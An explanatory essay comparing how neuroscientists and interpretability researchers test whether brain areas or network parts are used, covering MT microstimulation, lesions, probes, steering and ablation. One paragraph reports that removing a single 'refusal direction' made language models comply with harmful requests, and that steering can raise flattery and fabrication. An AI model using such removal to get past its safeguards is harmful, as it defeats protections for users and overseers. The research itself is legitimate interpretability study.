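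This approach doesn't replace sparse autoencoders, because researchers have to name the two functions before they start, and each part it finds may contain many features. But it shows a risk in looking for one direction per concept. In the networks that judged motion or colour, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that predicted 77% of the variance in motion strength. Removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. To impair judgements of motion without affecting judgements of colour, they had to remove a part with about 15 dimensions.

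## Does a response show that the information is used?

The networks that Saha and colleagues trained to judge motion contained a good signal of motion strength along one direction, but they performed almost as well without it. Neuroscientists face the same problem with cells. A cell's activity may vary with some property of the stimulus, and a researcher may be able to work out, or decode, the property from that activity, but neither fact shows that the animal's behaviour depends on it.

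Suppose two cells connect to a third, which triggers a movement. Cell 1 fires more for redder things and cell 2 fires more for faster ones. If their firing rates are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the third cell receives

input = 0 × *r*₁ + 1 × *r*₂

A researcher can decode the colour perfectly by giving cell 1 a weight of 1 and cell 2 a weight of 0. But the third cell doesn't use those weights, and the animal would move the same way if cell 1 died. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of people in which Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues could decode the category of a picture from many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the picture.

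One of the most thorough attempts to show that an animal uses the information its cells carry was made in the middle temporal area (MT), a small area in the dorsal stream of monkeys. More than 90% of MT cells respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and cells with similar preferences lie together in columns.

### The moving-dots task

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) reviews a series of experiments that all used the same task. A monkey keeps its eyes on a central point while a patch of flickering dots appears for a second or two. Some of the dots move in one direction and the rest reappear at random places. The patch then vanishes, two lights come on, and the monkey looks at the light in the direction it thinks the dots moved. It gets a drink if it is correct.

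The experimenter sets the difficulty by choosing the coherence, the percentage of dots that move together. At 100% the whole patch drifts one way, and at 0% there is only noise. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, explain why following one dot doesn't help. Every 45 milliseconds, each dot has a probability *p*, equal to the coherence, of moving with the signal, so it makes *n* such moves in a row with probability *p*ⁿ. At 10% coherence, only one dot in a hundred makes two in a row. The monkey has to combine many brief movements from all over the patch, and MT cells seem suited to provide that kind of signal.

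### Cells as sensitive as the animal

The researchers recorded from one MT cell at a time while the monkey did the task. They fitted the patch of dots to the cell's receptive field and moved the dots at the cell's preferred speed, in either its preferred direction or the opposite one.

To compare the cell with the monkey, they imagined an observer who sees only two spike counts. One comes from the cell, and the other from an "antineuron" that is identical except that it prefers the opposite direction. The observer chooses the direction preferred by whichever fired more. The cell's own responses to the opposite direction can stand in for the antineuron's, so

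probability correct = P(*R*preferred > *R*opposite)

where the two *R*s are spike counts drawn at random from trials in each direction. Suppose a cell fires 10, 14 and 18 spikes on three trials in its preferred direction, and 8, 12 and 16 on three trials in the opposite one. The preferred response is larger in six of the nine possible pairings, so the observer would be right 67% of the time.

One real cell reached 82% correct at a coherence of 4.4%. The monkey needed 6.1% on the same trials, but the difference could have been due to chance. Of 60 cells, 76% had thresholds within a factor of two of the monkey's. Britten and colleagues reached the same conclusion with 216 cells in 1992. Earlier studies of other visual abilities had usually found that only the best cells came close to the animal's performance, but most had measured cells and behaviour at different times, and often in different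 species.

This result is odd, because a monkey with thousands of such cells should be able to do much better than any one of them. Averaging *n* equally good cells reduces the noise variance from σ² to

σ² [1/*n* + *r*(1 − 1/*n*)]

where *r* is the correlation between the noise in any two cells. If *r* is 0, averaging 100 cells makes the signal ten times clearer. If *r* is 0.1, it makes the signal only about three times clearer, and adding more cells barely helps. Britten and colleagues therefore left two possibilities open: the monkey uses a few independent cells, or it uses many whose noise is correlated.

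The match shows that MT contains good enough information for the task, but not that the monkey uses it, since equally sensitive cells in an area the monkey ignored would give the same result.

### Cells that predict the choice

When the motion is weak, a monkey gives different answers to the same stimulus on different trials. *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (Britten, Newsome and colleagues, 1996) examined whether MT cells' firing varied with those answers. Its measure, choice probability, is the chance that a cell fired more on a trial when the monkey chose the cell's preferred direction than on a trial with the same stimulus when it chose the other direction. A value of 0.5 means that the cell's firing doesn't help predict the choice, and 1 means that it predicts every choice.

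Across 299 cells the average was about 0.55. A typical cell fired only 7% more when the monkey chose the cell's preferred direction, and for any one kind of stimulus only 25–29% of cells differed clearly from chance. But the relationship held even at 0% coherence, when the dots favored neither answer. It appeared within 50 milliseconds of the start of the response, and it shrank or vanished when the researchers changed the task so that the cell's signal was less useful.

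A cell can predict choices without influencing them. Its noise may be correlated with that of cells that do influence them, or MT may receive signals about a decision formed elsewhere. The eye movement may also explain the prediction. *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex* reports that MT cells fired more when the monkey was about to look towards their receptive fields, and that this accounted for much of the choice probability. This link between firing and eye movements arose through training, but silencing MT cells also biased the monkeys' answers, so it was not just a by-product.

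In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these influences by using a drug to silence the cells around the electrode. The drug stopped the spikes but not the local field potential, a fluctuating voltage that partly reflects the input a region receives. They recorded this voltage in MT and V4 in four monkeys, two for each area, and calculated choice probabilities from the strength of its fast and slower fluctuations.

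| Fluctuations per second | Choice probability before | Choice probability after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| 70–150 | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| 30–70 | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The local cells weren't firing, so the slower signal can't have affected the choice through their spikes. At least part of the activity in visual cortex that predicts a choice therefore comes from elsewhere. Hou and colleagues think the faster signal reflects the cells' real contribution to the decision. That is less certain, because fast fluctuations closely follow local spiking and would probably change when the spikes stop, whether or not the spikes had contributed to the decision.

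### Destroying MT, then stimulating it

In 1988 Newsome and Paré tested whether monkeys need MT by injecting a cell-killing poison into it. Newsome and colleagues report that a single injection destroyed two or three square millimetres of cortex, in the part of MT's map that corresponded to the patch of dots. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as much coherence as before. Its performance was normal when the dots appeared on the other side of the visual field, so it hadn't just lost interest. It could also still judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes on the affected side.

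With daily practice, the monkey recovered completely within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, improved but never fully recovered. Other pathways can therefore take over some, but not all, of MT's function.

The lesions did not rule out that MT merely supplies a steady background drive to some other area, which judges the direction. Newsome and colleagues called this possibility plausible, although extreme. If it were true, losing MT would impair the task even though nothing downstream used its direction signals.

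In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990), Salzman, Britten and Newsome tested this by adding activity instead of removing it. They placed an electrode among MT cells that shared a preferred direction and, on a random half of the trials, passed a current through it while the dots were visible. The current was so weak that it directly activated only cells within about a tenth of a millimetre of the electrode's tip, roughly the scale of a column.

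The probability that the monkey chooses the cells' preferred direction roughly follows

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bx* + λ*s*))

Here *x* is the coherence, counted as negative for motion in the opposite direction, and *s* is 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off. The constant *a* allows for a habitual preference. Dividing λ by *b* gives the amount of coherence that would have the same effect as the current. For example, if *b* is 0.2 per percentage point and λ is 2, the current has the same effect as adding 10 points of coherence. If *a* is 0, the current would raise the choice of the preferred direction from 50% to 88% at zero coherence.

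The current had a significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it shifted choices towards the cells' preferred direction. In two experiments that Newsome and colleagues plot, it affected choices as much as changing the dots' coherence by 7.7 and 20.1 percentage points. At two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the cells preferred opposite directions, it shifted choices in opposite directions. It had little or no effect when the dots were outside the cells' receptive field.

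This is one of the strongest cases in neuroscience because each experiment addresses a weakness in another. The recordings show that MT's signals are good enough to support the monkey's judgments, and the lesions show that the monkey needs the area. The lesions might impair the monkey by removing a general background drive, but that wouldn't explain why stimulation pushes choices toward the direction the local cells prefer. Stimulation makes cells fire together in an unusual way, so normal activity might not have the same effect. The choice probabilities help address this because they come from ordinary variation in firing.

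Newsome and colleagues warned that other kinds of motion perception might not depend on MT, since they had designed the stimulus to suit its cells. Later work supports this. Liu and Pack found in *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training* that silencing MT had little effect on monkeys trained with moving stripes. After training with dots, it impaired their perception of both dots and stripes. According to McGill University, the effects of training with dots could still be detected weeks later. Even with a complete description of MT cells' tuning, we wouldn't know whether a particular monkey relies on them.

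### A strong signal that decisions hardly seem to need

The lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, looked like an even better candidate for making the decision. Its cells help plan eye movements. During the dots task, an LIP cell whose receptive field contains one of the two targets gradually fires more as evidence for that target builds up, and its firing rises faster when the motion is stronger. We would expect this of a cell that adds up evidence over time.

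In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas in monkeys doing a similar task, then silenced each area with a drug.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the drug | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

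Silencing LIP didn't bias the monkeys towards either answer. The drug was working, because electrodes showed that cells had stopped firing, and in a separate task where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signals may reflect a decision that other areas make, although they allowed that LIP might contribute alongside areas that can make the decision without it.

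In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about one and a half times as much tissue and followed the monkeys' choices from the first trial. At first, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. This bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the cells were still silent. In the three monkeys that received the same drug as in the 2016 study, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. Averaging over many trials and sessions could therefore hide the bias.

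Katz and colleagues had looked for such a recovery and hadn't found one, so the amount of tissue silenced may matter more than the timing. The later study also doesn't clearly show that LIP adds up the evidence about motion. Silencing LIP mainly biased choices against one side, and it changed sensitivity inconsistently. Jeurissen and colleagues argue that this is expected when LIP is silenced in only one hemisphere, because the other LIP represents the evidence for both answers. But a loss of interest in targets on one side would look much the same. LIP probably has some influence on these decisions, though much less than its choice probability suggests.

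### Pushing a monkey towards "face"

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, applied the method from MT to face cells in IT. Two monkeys saw a noisy picture for 54 milliseconds and reported whether it was a face. The researchers measured how well the cells at each site distinguished faces from other things, using

*d*′ = (*M*face − *M*other) / √((σ²face + σ²other)/2)

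The *M*s are average responses across pictures, and the σ²s are the variances of those responses. A site that averages 30 spikes per second for faces and 20 for other things, with a standard deviation of 10 for each, has a *d*′ of 1. The researchers counted sites with a *d*′ above 1 as face-selective.

A brief current shifted choices towards "face" at 19 of 31 face-selective sites and at one of the 55 other sites. It did not shift choices significantly the other way at any site. More selective sites produced larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.64 when the current came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The correlation was not significant when the current came in the first 50 milliseconds, before IT normally responds to a picture.

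The monkeys could answer only "face" or "not a face", so we can't tell what they saw. The current might have made a picture look rounder. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* gives some reason to take this seriously, because it reports that stimulation also changed how some other things looked, including apples and cartoon houses. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) did the opposite kind of experiment in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*. They suppressed face cells and found that these cells help monkeys tell male from female faces. Monkeys do seem to use these cells' signals to judge faces, and perhaps other objects too.

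### Probes that find unused information

An interpretability researcher can fit a linear probe, the weighted sum that beat sparse autoencoders in the Google DeepMind test, to almost any property of the input. If the probe works, the property is decodable. Hu and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes then assumed that the network uses the property.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this assumption in 2021 with the language model BERT. They fitted a probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the property. Then they checked how well BERT could still fill in missing words. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

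Removing information about parts of speech hurt the model's performance a lot, but removing information about where phrases begin and end had almost no effect, even though a probe could read it well. Across the properties they tested, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model needed the information. In the same year, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that don't help with the task they were trained on.

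A probe can also give weight to units that don't carry the property, even when the network uses it. Suppose unit 1 carries a feature plus some noise, and unit 2 carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which leaves only the feature. The probe's weights are (1, −1), but the feature changes only unit 1, so the feature's direction is (1, 0). Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned researchers in 2014 not to treat the weights of a decoder trained on brain recordings as a map of where the signal is.

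### Selective units that hardly matter

Ari Morcos and colleagues asked in 2018 whether the units in an image-recognition network that respond mostly to one category are the ones it needs most. They scored each unit by

selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

where μmax is the unit's average activation for its favourite category and μrest is its average for all the others. They then removed units and measured the loss of accuracy. Highly selective units turned out to be no more important than unselective ones. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty as further evidence that selectivity predicts importance poorly.

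David Bau and colleagues found contrary cases in 2020, in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. When they removed the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, the network's accuracy on ski resorts fell from about 81% to 64%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. These units responded to things like snow and mountain tops. But Bau and colleagues had chosen the units for their importance before looking at what they responded to. The result therefore shows that important units can have a clear meaning, but not that a unit with a clear meaning is likely to be important.

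The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. If removing a unit lowers a network's accuracy by 36.5 percentage points on one of 365 equally common categories and has no effect on the others, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. Someone who looked only at the overall figure would think the unit was useless. The MT lesions would also have seemed harmless if Newsome and Paré had tested only stationary stripes.

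Selectivity also depends on which alternatives the researcher includes. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) presents a tool for finding selective units. The tool divides the strength of a unit's statistical association with one concept by the sum of its associations with every concept on a list. A unit with an association of 0.2 with heart disease and 0.05 with each of four other diagnoses has a selectivity for heart disease of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If the list had 36 other diagnoses, all at 0.05, the unit's selectivity would be 0.1. In a network that predicted outcomes for emergency patients, fewer than 1% of the units were significantly associated with particular diagnoses. Knauer and colleagues didn't test whether the network's predictions depended on those units.

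When Afraz and colleagues added activity to face cells, the more selective sites had more influence. This does not necessarily contradict the result of Morcos and colleagues, who removed activity. A unit may be able to push the output strongly in one direction and still be unnecessary because other units carry the same signal.

### Steering as microstimulation

The closest artificial counterpart to microstimulation is steering. Researchers change a layer's activations *h* while the network is running:

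*h* → *h* + α*v*

The direction *v* is often the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts, such as polite and rude ones, and α sets the strength. Steering lets a researcher change any combination of units by a known amount, and repeat the same input with and without the change. A physiologist can stimulate only the cells near the electrode, and doesn't know exactly how far the current spreads.

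In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in each of 13 open language models that largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as flattery and making things up. Adding a direction produced more of the trait and subtracting it produced less, though strong steering also made the models worse at general tasks.

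Steering doesn't always work this well. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared ways of making two of Google's Gemma models include a given concept in their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept in the activations but the worst for steering, as we might expect if their weights partly cancel noise. Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a direction can work on average and still push the answers to many individual prompts the wrong way. The MT result was much more consistent across sites, but the monkeys had only two possible answers. Steering can also backfire even when researchers have correctly identified what a feature represents, as it did with the security-risk features in Claude Mythos Preview.

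A direction may even pass both tests, decoding and steering, when the network doesn't normally use it. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how this can happen in 2023. Suppose unit 1 is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but the next layer ignores it. Unit 2 is always 0 on ordinary inputs, and the network's output is equal to whatever unit 2 contains. Now take the direction (1, 1):

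| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading along (1, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature absent | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Feature present, (1, 1) added | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Feature present, (1, 1) removed | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

On ordinary inputs, the output is the same whether the feature is present or not, even though the reading reveals the feature perfectly and adding or removing the direction changes the output. Both interventions change the output only because they activate unit 2, which is otherwise silent. The same could happen in a brain, where a current might activate a pathway that the animal doesn't normally use for the task. In this network, a researcher could discover the mistake by changing one unit at a time, or by checking whether the output varies with the feature when nobody intervenes.

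## What can be learned by destroying a part?

Microstimulation and steering add activity to a system. The older way to find out what a part does is to remove it and see what goes wrong. Neurologists have long studied people with brain damage from strokes, wounds or poisoning, and physiologists later destroyed chosen areas in animals, as Newsome and Paré did with MT. Interpretability researchers ablate parts of artificial networks by removing their activations or replacing them with others.

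Suppose a monkey does badly at a task after losing an area. To conclude that the area normally contributes to the task, a researcher needs four premises:

1. Performance dropped when the area was gone.
2. The damage removed that area and nothing else.
3. The remaining areas work as they did before.
4. The drop is specific to this task and doesn't come from something every task needs, such as alertness.

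Observing that an animal manages without a brain area is not enough to conclude that the area contributes nothing. That conclusion also requires assuming that no other area can take over its work.

### Losing one kind of sight

In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described L.M., a woman whose brain was damaged on both sides, in a region that probably included the human counterpart of MT. She could see colours and recognise objects, but she saw almost no movement. When she poured tea, the stream looked frozen, and she couldn't tell when to stop because she didn't see the level rise. People in a room seemed to be in one place and then suddenly in another.

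Other patients see the world in shades of grey after damage to the underside of the visual cortex, although their eyes still respond normally to different wavelengths. Some of them still see movement well.

L.M.'s case is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. This is weak evidence that the two abilities have separate machinery, because one may just need more of the same machinery. If motion and colour vision both depended on the same 100 cells, and motion needed 80 of them and colour needed 40, a stroke that killed 50 would abolish motion vision and spare colour vision. But no amount of damage to these cells could abolish colour vision and spare motion vision, so a patient with that pattern rules out this explanation and, together with L.M., forms a double dissociation.

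The best-known double dissociation in vision concerns the ventral and dorsal streams. Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues studied D.F., a woman who could no longer recognise objects by their shape after carbon monoxide poisoning damaged mainly her ventral stream. She did badly when asked to turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but when asked to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. People with optic ataxia, which follows damage to the parietal lobe, can often recognise an object but reach for it in the wrong place or with the hand at the wrong angle. In 1992, Goodale and Milner proposed that the ventral stream supports recognition and the dorsal stream guides action.

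The contrast is not entirely clean. D.F. also had some damage outside the ventral stream, and many people with optic ataxia reach quite well for things they look at directly. In 2012 Thomas Schenk had D.F. reach for objects she saw in a mirror, so that her hand closed on empty space. Her grip no longer matched the objects' size, which suggests that touch had been helping her. Goodale's group replied that pretending to grasp something is a different task from grasping it.

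These patients showed that people can separately lose the ability to see motion, colour or shape, so these abilities must depend on at least partly different tissue. This does not show what that tissue computes, or even that it forms separate modules. In 1995 David Plaut damaged an artificial network that read words by way of their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set impaired concrete words more, even though both sets took part in reading every word.

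### How the inference fails

Cutting out a patch of brain also cuts the fibres that pass through it on their way elsewhere. For decades, monkeys that had lost the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, seemed slow to adjust when a choice stopped being rewarded. In 2013 Peter Rudebeck and colleagues destroyed the area with a poison that kills cells but spares passing fibres, and the monkeys adjusted normally. The earlier deficit had probably come from the cut fibres. Strokes damage both cells and fibres, so studies of stroke patients usually can't separate the two effects.

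The brain can compensate for a lesion, which hides what the destroyed part contributed. One of the monkeys with partial MT lesions recovered completely within a week, and a researcher who tested it only after it recovered would have thought that the missing tissue didn't matter.

Redundancy can do the same from the start. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, gives an example from eye movements. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Monkeys that permanently lose one of them have only temporary difficulties, unless they lose the other as well.

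The result of removing a part is easy to misdescribe, even when it was the right part and nothing has compensated for its loss. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that taking a resistor out of a radio may make it howl, but this doesn't make the resistor a howl suppressor. The howl is what the circuit does without the resistor. Gregory complained that physiologists had used this reasoning to name "suppressor regions" of the brain. L.M.'s case likewise shows what a brain does without the damaged tissue. What MT's cells respond to, and which way the monkey's choices shift when a current activates them, are better grounds for calling MT a motion area.

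### A skill that survived lesions but not silencing

Sudden damage can also disturb distant healthy areas. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise paw movement. The same laboratory had already found that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex. But when the researchers used a drug to silence a much smaller part of motor cortex, the rats' success rate collapsed and their movements became irregular. Activating the area with light also disrupted the skill.

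They found this by chance, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. An injection accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex, and Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

The researchers studied zebra finches to see what was happening downstream. In these birds, a small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the area that controls the timing of the song. Birds without Nif sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery. But when an injection temporarily silenced Nif, birds produced something like a young bird's babble, much as birds without HVC do. Injecting the same dose slightly above Nif had no effect.

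The researchers then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC, and analysed the four birds that had lost more than 80% of it. Activity in HVC fell at once. The birds began singing again after about an hour, and some of their songs were badly degraded. Over the next few days, the song and the pattern of HVC activity returned to what they had been before.

Otchy and colleagues explain this with a model of HVC as a chain of cells, each triggering the next. Suppose a cell fires when its input reaches 10, and it gets 8 from the previous cell and 3 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 8, so the chain stops there. Cells that fire too little tend to become more excitable, and if this one's threshold drops to 7, the chain runs again. Nif supplied input that HVC needed until it adapted, but no information about which note comes next. Otchy and colleagues call this role permissive, as opposed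 to an instructive role, in which an area supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs.

Part of their argument is that the animals couldn't have relearned the skill, because they had no practice. This is good evidence, but recovery without practice doesn't always mean that the damaged area was dispensable. Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again* describes an experiment that silenced about 70% of the cells in HVC itself. The birds could no longer sing their song properly, but it returned after ten days in which they didn't sing at all. Perhaps the surviving cells were enough, but that explanation is less plausible when nearly all of Nif is gone.

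The finding also complicates the LIP results, where the monkeys' bias faded over a few hundred trials although the cells were still silent. Jeurissen and colleagues interpreted the fading as compensation by other areas, but it might partly have been due to other areas recovering from the sudden loss of LIP's input.

### Silencing one side, then both

Lesioning several parts together can reveal effects that don't appear when only one is lesioned. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied an area at the front of the motor cortex where activity builds up before a mouse makes a planned movement. They used light to silence the area on one side of the brain while the mouse was waiting to respond. The activity quickly returned when the light went off.

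Janelia/HHMI's *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016) explains why this was surprising. In existing models, activity resumed where it had stopped and stayed behind for the rest of the trial. In the mice, it caught up to where it would have been without the interruption.

The researchers then silenced both sides at once. The activity that distinguished one planned movement from the other didn't recover, and the mice did poorly. When the researchers cut the fibres connecting the two hemispheres, each side could still maintain its plan, but a silenced side could no longer recover. Each hemisphere therefore held its own copy of the plan, and the connection let one copy restore the other. If the researchers had only silenced one side, they would have learned none of this and might have concluded that the area was unimportant.

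Even this account doesn't fit every mouse. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both sides while silencing one. In some animals, each side kept its information when the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left side removed the information on the right, while silencing the right had little effect on the left. The mice had been feeling an object with their right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere. The imbalance reversed in mice trained with the object on the left. The organisation that a lesion reveals may therefore depend on the animal's training.

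### Three ways to ablate a unit

Artificial networks remove several of these difficulties. A researcher can ablate one unit without damaging its neighbours, and the weights stay fixed, so the network can't recover or relearn. But later layers still need an input value from the ablated unit, so the researcher has to choose one. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different input.

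Suppose a unit has an activation of 7 for true statements and 5 for false ones, which are equally common, and the network's output is max(0, *a* − 4), where *a* is that activation. For a true statement, the three methods give three answers:

| Replacement | Activation | Output | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| From a false statement | 5 | 1 | 2 |

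Mean ablation removes a unit's information about truth but keeps its usual level of activity. Zero ablation removes both and puts the unit in a state that no ordinary input produces. Resampling from a false statement supplies the wrong information.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Let *m* be the midpoint between a unit's activations for two contrasting inputs, and Δ the activation for the other input minus the activation for this one. Replacing the activation with *v* then amounts to a dose of

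λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

Here *m* is 6 and Δ is 5 − 7 = −2. Leaving the unit alone gives λ = 1, replacing its value with the mean gives 0, and replacing it with the value from a false statement gives −1. Setting it to zero gives −6, far outside the range that occurs naturally. Two researchers who ablate the same unit in different ways therefore change it by different amounts, usually without knowing how large those amounts are.

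Zero ablation has another side effect in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Before producing an output, a transformer adds up the contributions of its parts and divides the sum by its overall size. If removing one part shrinks that size from 10 to 8, another part's unchanged contribution of 4 becomes 0.5 after the division instead of 0.4. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one attention head in a small model, in the cases where the head contributed most. The overall size shrank in all of those cases under zero ablation, in about 99% under mean ablation and in 91% under resampling.

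### Two units with the same job

Redundancy defeats single ablations however carefully a researcher chooses the replacement. Let two units each have an activation of 1 when a face is present, and let the network report a face if their sum is at least 1:

| Units removed | Sum | Network reports a face? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Yes |
| First | 1 | Yes |
| Second | 1 | Yes |
| Both | 0 | No |

When two units can each support the same ability, ablating them one at a time can make each seem unnecessary, even though removing both abolishes the ability. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

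The same model provides a real example. Told that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, it should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found three attention heads that copy the right name into the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from a normal value of 2.57. Eight other heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times the total damage from removing each head individually.

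Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant unit in every measurement made on one unit of the intact network. They solve this by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main heads, and measuring how much the effect grows. In the face example, removing the second unit has no effect while the first is present, but abolishes the ability once the first is gone.

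Researchers scored the method by the probability that it ranks a known backup head above another head, so guessing gives 0.5. The method, which first removes the three main heads, scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact network. The score fell to 0.40 when the researchers started by removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage. The method requires researchers to know the main heads already.

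### Does a language model repair itself?

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a larger model from Google DeepMind that was completing factual statements. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the likeliest word also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts during training, although dropout had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn to compensate in this way.

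Rushing and Nanda then ablated individual heads in several models running on ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the score of the correct next word with how much the score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. The network compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the compensation was partial and very uneven. For some words there was almost none, and for others the score rose above its original level.

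Calling this "repair" may repeat the mistake that Gregory warned about. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of the effect to the rescaling described above. They traced some of the rest to units that routinely cancel some of what earlier parts write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later unit subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no other part has taken over the head's job.

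They doubted that one mechanism could explain everything. Ahmad and colleagues argue that one mostly does, and that the apparent repair comes from parts that were already pushing against the ablated one. A single ablation can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a counterweight that eases off gradually, so they varied the dose. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they fitted each later component's contribution to the correct answer with

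contribution = *own* + γλ

where *own* is what it contributes when the ablated part carries no information, and γ is its response to the dose. A counterweight has a negative γ. With *own* at 1 and γ at −3, it contributes −2 in the intact network, 1 when the dose is 0 and 4 when the dose is −1. It seems to come to the rescue, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

Of 81 components that the ablation could affect, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero, and 52 were counterweights. The fitted lines predicted contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, but they held only within the natural range of activations. The evidence is also limited because the researchers had chosen components whose output weights concerned words for truth or falsehood. In GPT-2 small's names task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all as counterweights.

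Models may well contain backups of both kinds. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped, and backup heads contributed more. Brains show something like the second response. According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, silencing a group of hippocampal cells that had been active when a mouse was in one place made previously quiet cells active there.

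### From "it matters" to "it does this job"

An ablation can also suggest the wrong location for a function. Suppose unit A always has an activation of 4, and unit B computes max(0, *A* + *x* − 4), where *x* is 3 when a face is present and 0 otherwise. Setting A to zero makes B output 0 even when a face is present, so a researcher might conclude that A detects faces. Setting A to its mean of 4 changes nothing, which is enough here to show that A plays the same permissive role as Nif. The equivalent in a bird would be to replace Nif's input to HVC with a steady artificial one.

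Successfully changing a model can also mislead, because an edit can override a fact without touching the place the model normally gets it from. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject of a factual statement, such as the name of a building, then restored activations one place at a time to see which brought back the right answer. This pointed to the model's middle layers, and they changed facts by editing weights there. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where this method located a fact was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit.

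Hu and colleagues propose a sequence of questions to keep such inferences apart. It starts with how far a result depends on the measurement, whether to study units or populations, and whether the network uses the information found in it. The remaining questions are:

1. What job does the part do?
2. How do the parts depend on one another?
3. What stays the same across inputs, training runs and models, and does this suggest studying something else?

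Researchers can take these in any order and return to earlier ones. Li and colleagues answered the question about dependence experimentally for the mouse's two hemispheres. As an example of something that stays the same, Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a network's algorithm changed little during training while different components came to carry it out.

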